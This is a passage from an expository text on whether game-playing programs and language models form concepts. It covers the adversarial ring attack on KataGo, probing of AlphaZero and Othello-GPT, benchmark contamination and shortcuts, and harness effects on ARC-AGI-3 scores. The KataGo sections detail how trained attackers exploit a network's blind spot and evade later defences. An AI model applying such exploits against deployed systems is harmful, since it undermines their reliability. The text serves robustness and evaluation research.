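KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. It examines many possible continuations before each move. Small networks that never had to be very good might explain the Atari failures, but they can't explain KataGo's.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill that beginners start learning almost at once.

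Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept the board and the rules and changed only the opponent. They trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict replies. Their first attacker exploited the end of the game, when a player may pass instead of placing a stone, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. To block this, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass too early, and then they trained another attacker.

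Training the new attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when that version did not look ahead. Against ordinary KataGo, it won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

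The attacker is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked among the beginners. It wins against KataGo by a single plan:

1. It builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. It fills the ring's last empty points and captures the whole group.

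For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse closely, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that Go programs have trouble judging groups that loop round and connect to themselves. The researchers tested this with pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but each group's prospects and the best next moves were the same in both. Many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations. KataGo's judgment of whether a group is alive therefore depends on whether the group forms a ring, even when the ring makes no difference. Its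 judgments are right for the shapes that come up in ordinary games, which is enough to beat professionals.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 out of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have used the attack against several more Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

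Examining more continuations corrects some of KataGo's losing mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake after examining 1,600 continuations. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining a million, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

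### Training against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

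Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether better defences would hold. KataGo had received more than twice as much of this special training by the end of 2023, but a new attacker with larger rings beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rule against repeating a position stopped it from taking one back. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

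The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions, again with a ring. The ring attack also worked when the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program against itself is a cause, because an identical opponent may never lead it into the positions it misjudges.

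The failed defences are more informative than the original defeat. Complete rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo could be expected to know little about them. But it then trained on many examples of rings and still lost when the shape changed. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a general rule that works for all of them. The training did have some effect, as later attackers generally won less often when KataGo looked far ahead, and much more training might close the gap.

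### Explaining the failures

The simplest defence of the Atari programs is that their training didn't reward generalising. The ball was always the same shade and the opponent always followed it, so nothing in the reward favoured a more general rule. This explains the results for the recoloured Breakout, the moved bar and the frozen opponent in Pong well, but it also means that a high score on the original game is no evidence of a concept. The reward is not the whole explanation, though, because IMPALA had the same narrow training and still did well in Freeway when the cars stopped. A program's design also affects how much it generalises, even when the reward doesn't favour generalising.

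A second defence is that people come to a game knowing what a ball, a road or a ladder is, while the programs start with nothing. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) describes experiments that kept players from using some of this knowledge. In one, people played a game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, and the researchers filled the empty space with textures that looked like the platforms and ladders. The objects were still visible, but players could no longer tell at a glance where they could walk or climb. They did significantly worse, about as badly as players of a version that hid what the objects were.

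Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the difference in learning speed, and probably why people cope so easily with stopped cars. It does less to explain why a program loses track of a recoloured ball after 900 hours of Breakout. It also matters less in Go, where people have to learn from the game itself which groups are alive, usually from far fewer games than KataGo played.

Human experts surely have blind spots too. In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell when the maze changed, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that some players may have memorised a safe route, though fatigue is another possible cause. Nobody has trained an attacker against a frozen copy of a human champion for millions of moves, and such an attacker might find a serious weakness. So a weakness in KataGo does not by itself show that it understands Go less well than a person does. KataGo compares less well once both have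 had a chance to learn from their defeats, because a person who has lost a ring of stones can usually recognise the next one, even if it has a different shape.

If narrow training is the main cause, more varied training should make the drop smaller. The experiments above only partly support this. A3C trained on random mixtures of good and bad bricks and still did not aim for the good side when the researchers separated them. Blüml and colleagues also point to earlier work in which programs trained on freshly generated levels still learned the wrong goal. KataGo's extra training protected it against the attacks it had trained on, but much less well against new versions.

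## Looking inside networks for concepts

KataGo's defeats show that it misjudges rings of stones, but to learn what its network computes instead of the right answer, researchers have to examine the network itself. Each unit outputs a number, called its activation, and researchers can record all of these numbers while the network runs. Interpreting them is hard because a single layer may have thousands of activations, none of them labeled.

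### Reading a property and then changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network keeps track of check, which means an attack on the king of the player whose turn it is. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on many positions and record the activations z of one layer for each.
2. Label each position according to whether there is a check.
3. Leave the network as it is and train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the label from z. Most probes are linear, so they compute a weighted sum of the activations, w·z + b, and answer "check" if the sum is high enough.
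4. Try the probe on positions that it did not train on.
5. Push the activations along the direction w until the probe's answer changes, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the choice of move changes as it should.

Some studies stop after step 4, but a good result at that point proves little, because the answer was already in the input. Anyone who knows the rules can work out from the board whether there is a check. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give the example of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. A probe measures how easy the answer is to extract. It has to be simple, since a powerful probe could learn to detect check by itself. Its score also has to be compared with the scores of probes trained on the raw input and on an untrained network.

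A probe may also pick up a stand-in for the property. In Pong, the opponent's paddle was usually level with the ball, so a probe for the ball's height could do well by reading the paddle's height. The network may also encode the property but never use it. Step 5 tests for use, but it doesn't rule out a stand-in, because changing the "ball" activity would move the program's own paddle even if that activity tracked the opponent's paddle. To tell the two apart, researchers need situations where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights, such as the games with the frozen opponent.

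### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network turns a position into a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and a search algorithm uses the network to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues (2022) examined the network without the search to see whether it represented concepts that people use.

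They counted as a concept anything that a program can compute from a position. A simple one is whether the player still has both bishops, and a more elaborate one gives a score for how freely the pieces can move. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for each layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in a million training steps. If a concept has the value c, the probe predicts ĉ and the average value is c̄, the probe's score is

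r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

so a perfect probe gets 1 and one that always predicts the average gets 0.

For many concepts, the score stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. Probes for Stockfish's overall verdict on a position scored above 0.75 from about 64,000 steps. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network itself seems to look at least one move ahead.

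McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from a handful of Stockfish's concepts, and followed how much weight each concept needed as training went on. Together with the network's choice of openings, this gives a rough timetable:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) and space start to predict the estimate |
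| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to count a little |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to prefer standard openings |
| 32,000 and after | King safety, threats and mobility count much more |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those that players commonly use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between copies of AlphaZero before he had seen these results. The order in which he thought AlphaZero learned concepts agrees with the probes. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude sense of material, while the one from 32,000 steps, which beat it in all 100 games, had a solid one. He thought the next copy, from 64,000 steps, was better mainly at judging king safety.

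The match with human concepts is inexact. Among one probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation were 12 positions that the probe rated much higher for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish calculates exchanges separately, so its evaluation need not account for the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently does. The probe had found a concept similar to Stockfish's but not identical to it. Probes for several pawn concepts did badly throughout, but the method may be at fault, because it pushed each probe to rely on few activations and so could miss a property spread across many squares.

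Some concepts, including threats and the difference in material, were easy to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The transformer's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", which may be right, but McGrath and colleagues offer two more ordinary explanations for AlphaZero. The network may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

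None of this shows that AlphaZero's moves depend on the concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, and explain why it is difficult to intervene on a single concept in chess. For example, a pinned queen stands between an attacker and its own king. If a researcher moves the queen to safety to test how the network responds, the king is in check, so two concepts have changed at once. Altering the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may create a state that no real position produces, and the output may then be meaningless.

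Another way to test whether a network uses a concept is to set up positions in which a player with the concept would choose a particular move. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) uses such positions and probes to study an AlphaZero program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board. By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns in the study to win. It was worse at avoiding useless moves, playing a move that could not affect the game in 25% of the relevant tests. Probes were also worse at detecting the concept of a useless move. A program can win almost every game without this concept, so perfecting it brings little extra reward in training.

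### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players did not have. When AlphaZero searches, it chooses one line of play over others. The researchers recorded the network's activations z along the chosen line and along worse ones. They then looked for a direction v that measures something the chosen line has more of, meaning that v·z is higher at each step of that line than in the worse ones. Of the directions that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

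Most directions found in this way are of no interest, so the researchers filtered them:

- To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

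Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

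Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from a quarter to nearly half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than chance, but by a much narrower margin.

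The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The researchers admit that it is hard to say what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

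### A board recovered from lists of moves

AlphaZero receives the board as its input, but Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, receives only a list of moves. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show the board position. The network was trained only to predict legal next moves and was not given the rules.

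Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that probes could read the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations, the network's predictions changed too. Linear probes had not worked well, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white, while the network had stored whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested for ownership instead of colour, and linear probes then worked. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is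 then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only add up multiples of m and t, and no such sum can separate black from white in all four combinations of m and t.

The edit is now simple too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how a researcher can add a disc to an empty square by pushing the activations in the direction that represents a disc of the player about to move. The network then predicts moves as if the disc were there. This is much better evidence than a probe score, because the rules of Othello determine in advance which moves should become legal.

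Later work has mostly supported this account. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. This weakens the objection that the probe, rather than the model, computes the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual view that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves.

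The procedure may be less tidy than this. Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network has more than one way of predicting moves near the end of a game. It may use a shortcut at that stage, when few squares are empty and knowing which ones may be almost enough for a good guess. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a version with a single layer. One layer cannot replay a long game move by move, so much of the board must be recoverable by a cruder calculation over the whole list of moves. The training data also matter. Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each prediction, and the maps were very different for a network trained on artificial games and one trained on championship games.

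### Orbits without Newton's law

Othello-GPT recovered a state of the world, namely where the discs are. The law of reflection that Constantin missed in Breakout is a rule about how the state changes, and a network could track the ball perfectly without having it. The closest modern test concerns planets. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r as

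F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The same formula applies to any planet and any star.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets accurately. They then tested whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). A small amount of new data always fits many rules, so a network's predictions beyond that data depend on its inductive bias, meaning its existing tendency towards some rules over others. If this network had organised its predictions around gravity, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly, but they were not. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law.

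The network's accurate predictions are weak evidence that it learned the law of gravitation, because accurate prediction doesn't require the law. Before Newton, Kepler predicted the orbits well by describing them as ellipses. One can object that nobody had trained the network on forces. The same objection applies to the Breakout program, whose reward depended on bricks and never on angles. The planet study improves on Constantin's video because it tests for the law directly.

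A more serious objection is that the network might contain something equivalent to Newton's law in a form that a few examples can't bring out. The study can't rule this out, but even then the law would be of little use for learning anything new. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same mechanics. Knowing the law of reflection similarly helps a person who moves from Breakout to billiards.

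The Othello and planet results may differ because the tasks require different things. Predicting legal moves in the middle of an Othello game is hard without representing something like the board, so training pushes the network towards such a representation. A planet's next position usually follows smoothly from its last few, so a network can predict it correctly in many ways.

### Equal outputs and disordered insides

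Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), suspect that the usual way of training tends to leave networks disordered inside even when their outputs are right. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network splits what should be one thing into separate pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

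Imagine two programs that both return twice any whole number. One uses the same procedure for every number, while the other uses separate procedures for even and odd numbers. No test of doubling can distinguish them. But if an engineer changes one procedure in each program to triple numbers instead, the first program gets every answer right and the second gets half of them wrong. If the engineer changed the second program's procedure for odd numbers, and the program also used that procedure to work out dates, the dates would be wrong too.

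*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about networks in general, that two representations can agree on all observed data and still disagree after an intervention. KataGo's results are consistent with this. Training the network on one kind of ring did not protect it against slightly different rings, as one would expect if it had separate representations for things that a person treats as one. But the results don't confirm this explanation, because nobody examined how the network represented the rings.

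Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis challenges what they call representational optimism, the mostly unstated belief that networks form better representations as they grow. An optimist could point to Othello-GPT, where a simple edit to the network's representation of one square changes its predictions correctly. That would be difficult if the information about the square were scattered across many unrelated parts of the network. The similarity between Yuan and Søgaard's seven models also suggests that training does not settle on an arbitrary arrangement. These findings are good evidence against the claim that training always produces disordered representations, but the hypothesis describes only a tendency, and the hints of several mechanisms near the end of an Othello game are what a mild fracture would look like. Othello is also unusually tidy, with 64 squares and three possible states for each.

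If a program only ever does the task it was trained on, its internal structure mostly doesn't matter as long as its outputs are right. Constantin was worried about systems that have to go beyond that task, where hidden internal disorder can lead to wrong answers.

### Constantin's definition after these experiments

Constantin required a concept to pick out the same things when the raw data are described differently. Othello-GPT meets part of this requirement. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and probes read the board correctly from games they were not trained on. The network therefore does more than group similar-looking lists of moves, which is all her account of a percept would suggest. AlphaZero's concepts likewise appear in human games, although it trained only on its own games.

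But the input format never changes in these studies. Othello-GPT accepts moves in one notation, and AlphaZero accepts a board in one layout, so researchers can't run the upgraded camera test on either. They can run a stricter test on a language model, because it can receive the same chess position as a list of moves or as a description in English or French. Suppose a researcher finds the direction for "the queen is under attack" using only the list of moves. If pushing along that direction also changes the model's answers about the French description, the concept still applies after a real change of format.

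She also wanted concepts to take part in general claims, and the evidence for this is much weaker. AlphaZero's estimates rise with extra material in a very wide range of positions, so its network has at least a general tendency that matches a rule of thumb. The planet network lacked the general law that would have explained its own predictions. Othello-GPT may apply one rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board, which is what Marcus means by binding values to a variable, or it may have learned separate habits for each square. Editing the network to add a disc to one square can't distinguish these possibilities, because the linear probes have separate weights for each of the 64 squares. A researcher would have to alter how the network handles trapped discs in one part of the board and see whether the same change appears in all the others.

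## Reworded questions and unfamiliar puzzles

A language model accepts questions in almost any wording, so researchers can test it much as they tested the game-playing programs, by changing details that should not matter. If the score drops, the original score probably overstated the model's ability. The model may have trained on the test questions or used a shortcut to reach the right answers, or its developers may have tuned it to the test's format.

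### Leaked questions, shortcuts and familiar formats

Language models train on text from the web, where researchers usually publish their benchmarks. Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. One way to check for this is to write new questions of the same kind. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did this for ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that has been public since 2023. Eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the answer to an old counting puzzle is usually a separate bar of the right length, while the new ones require coloured stripes on top of the original grid.

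A model can also do well on questions it has never seen if the answers follow a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found patterns in vision benchmarks that a model can use to answer questions without looking at the picture or video. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects in a picture is nearer, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the nearer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

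Brown and colleagues measured how much the patterns can raise a score by giving a small language model only the text of the questions. They split each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on the questions and answers in four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench.

A developer can benefit from this without having the test's answers. When the researchers trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from better guessing rather than better vision. On other benchmarks, general knowledge is enough to answer many questions. MMMU asks about images in subjects that require a lot of knowledge, and GPT-4o correctly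 answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images.

Tuning to the format is harder to spot because it can happen without leaked questions or a faulty test. A developer trains a model on many practice questions laid out like those on the test, and the model improves more at handling that layout than at the skill being tested. Presenting the same questions in a different layout should reveal this.

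### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each one in 50 ways. For example, a problem about a girl who has 12 marbles and buys 3 bags of 8 might become one about a boy who has 17 and buys 4 bags of 9, which is solved with the same steps.

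Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, such as a remark that four of the pencils in a box are blunt when the question asks how many pencils there are. They suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data.

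Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found much weaker evidence for this. Their analysis left out the irrelevant clauses. For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a right answer = aᵢ + b·V + c·γ

Here aᵢ is a baseline for template i, because some problems are harder than others. V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The last term, γ, measures the size of the numbers in the question by adding their base-10 logarithms. For the marble problem, this sum rises from log 12 + log 3 + log 8 ≈ 2.46 to log 17 + log 4 + log 9 ≈ 2.79. If b is below zero, the new versions are harder for some reason other than the size of their numbers.

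Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also generally had larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared in all four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried.

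There may have been a drop even if the result isn't statistically significant, especially with only 100 original questions. A model that gets 80 of them right has a standard error of four points on that score alone. The fact that so many models did worse is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers, most models would do better on them.

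The irrelevant clauses are therefore the better evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models solved examples with similar clauses, and the models still performed poorly. This weakens the objection that pupils also expect every number in a school problem to matter.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The drop from changing names and numbers was already negligible for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8b, so it was not a general property of language models even then. Newer models are used on much harder mathematics, and neither the original result nor its reanalysis is a good guide to what they can do.

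### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Even a model that can solve a problem with new numbers may understand only part of a concept. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after the sham villages Potemkin supposedly built. They asked models to define a concept and then use it. A model might correctly explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then write one whose first line has six.

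Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and the questions are chosen to catch those misunderstandings. Someone who answers them all correctly has probably understood the subject. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the same exam without understanding the subject. The researchers looked for such cases by asking models to classify examples of a concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones, and report that failures were widespread.

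This is a good reason not to accept a definition as proof of understanding. Definitions are common in training text, so reciting one is probably the easiest part of the test. It is less clear that the failures show a missing concept. People also break rules they can recite, and a miscounted syllable may be a slip. To tell a slip from a misunderstanding, a researcher has to ask the same question several times and see whether the model keeps getting it wrong.

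### Chollet's puzzles

Rewording an old question is a limited test of understanding, since the model may have practised that type of question thousands of times. Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to make such practice less useful. He equates intelligence with efficient learning, so each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it. The rules draw on knowledge he thought nearly everybody has, about objects, small numbers, and simple shapes and positions.

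A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner, with every cell right. Grids range from one cell to 30×30, in up to ten colours. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each colour. Here is a very small example, invented for illustration:

| | Input | Output |
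|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 4 7 | 4 |
| Example 2 | 9 6 1 | 6 |
| Test | 8 5 3 | ? |

A person who sees coloured squares will probably notice that the output is the middle square, and answer 5. But the output is also the second-smallest number each time, and this rule gives 5 as well. If the test were 5 8 3, the first rule would give 8 and the second would give 5. The person is unlikely to think of the second rule, because no colour is smaller than another.

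Since the digits are arbitrary, replacing each one with a symbol such as & or # leaves the puzzle unchanged. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, made this change when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the original puzzle set, its accuracy in two runs was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%.

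The researchers took this as a sign that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because long rows of punctuation are harder for a language model to read. Still, GPT-5.2 solved most of the original puzzles in a format it had probably never practised. Its usual score overstated its ability, but by much less than a sceptic might have expected.

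### The scores since 2019

ARC has had three versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what each control does and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the games newly require.

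| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Before 2024 | Most approaches | Below 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entries | About 55% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, low and high effort | 76% and 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading models | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | Leading models | About 95% |
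| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The rows are not all comparable. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, notes that the competition entries had to run on limited resources, while o3 and its successors did not. Unlike the other scores, the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it won. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished.

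### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that produced such different scores. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

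OpenAI had already complained about ARC Prize's harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support its complaint.

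As ARC Prize describes it, the Adapter preserves the model's own work and adds nothing about how any game works, so the harness did not solve the games for Astra. A person who forgot every thought after each move would play badly too. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind. The 62.7% suggests it is much worse at deciding what to write down for later, which is also part of learning. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, since it provides all the information a player needs.

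Whether "the model itself" understands the games depends on whether its memory counts as part of it. Excluding the memory seems arbitrary, because OpenAI trains and sells the model with it. But if the memory counts, a score measures a model and a harness together, so scores from different harnesses can't show how much models have improved. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own news coverage made this mistake. Astra's score on the standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%.

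It is unclear which feature of the Adapter matters most. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter and 35.2% in the standard harness. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gap probably comes from the handling of long histories or some other difference.

Astra's notes are better evidence about understanding than either score. Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game with guards to find routes, model the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A program that predicts how a patrol will move is close to what Constantin found missing in the Breakout player.

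Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Adapter, which it could hardly have done by trial and error. The games are still a limited test because they have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A right answer to one of the grid puzzles doesn't show which rule the solver used. Mitchell's group has studied this problem for several years. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, groups simple ARC-style puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", so that a tester can check whether a program that handles a concept in one puzzle can handle it in others. The group had earlier found that programs could beat people at RAVEN, another set of visual puzzles, without learning general concepts.

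In the 2025 study, Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to solve 480 ConceptARC items and state the rule they had used. The models received the grids as either digits or pictures and could run code. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or a wrong one. People had done the same puzzles as pictures in an earlier study.

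| | Right answers, text | Of these, unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, pictures | Of these, unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 29% | 30% |
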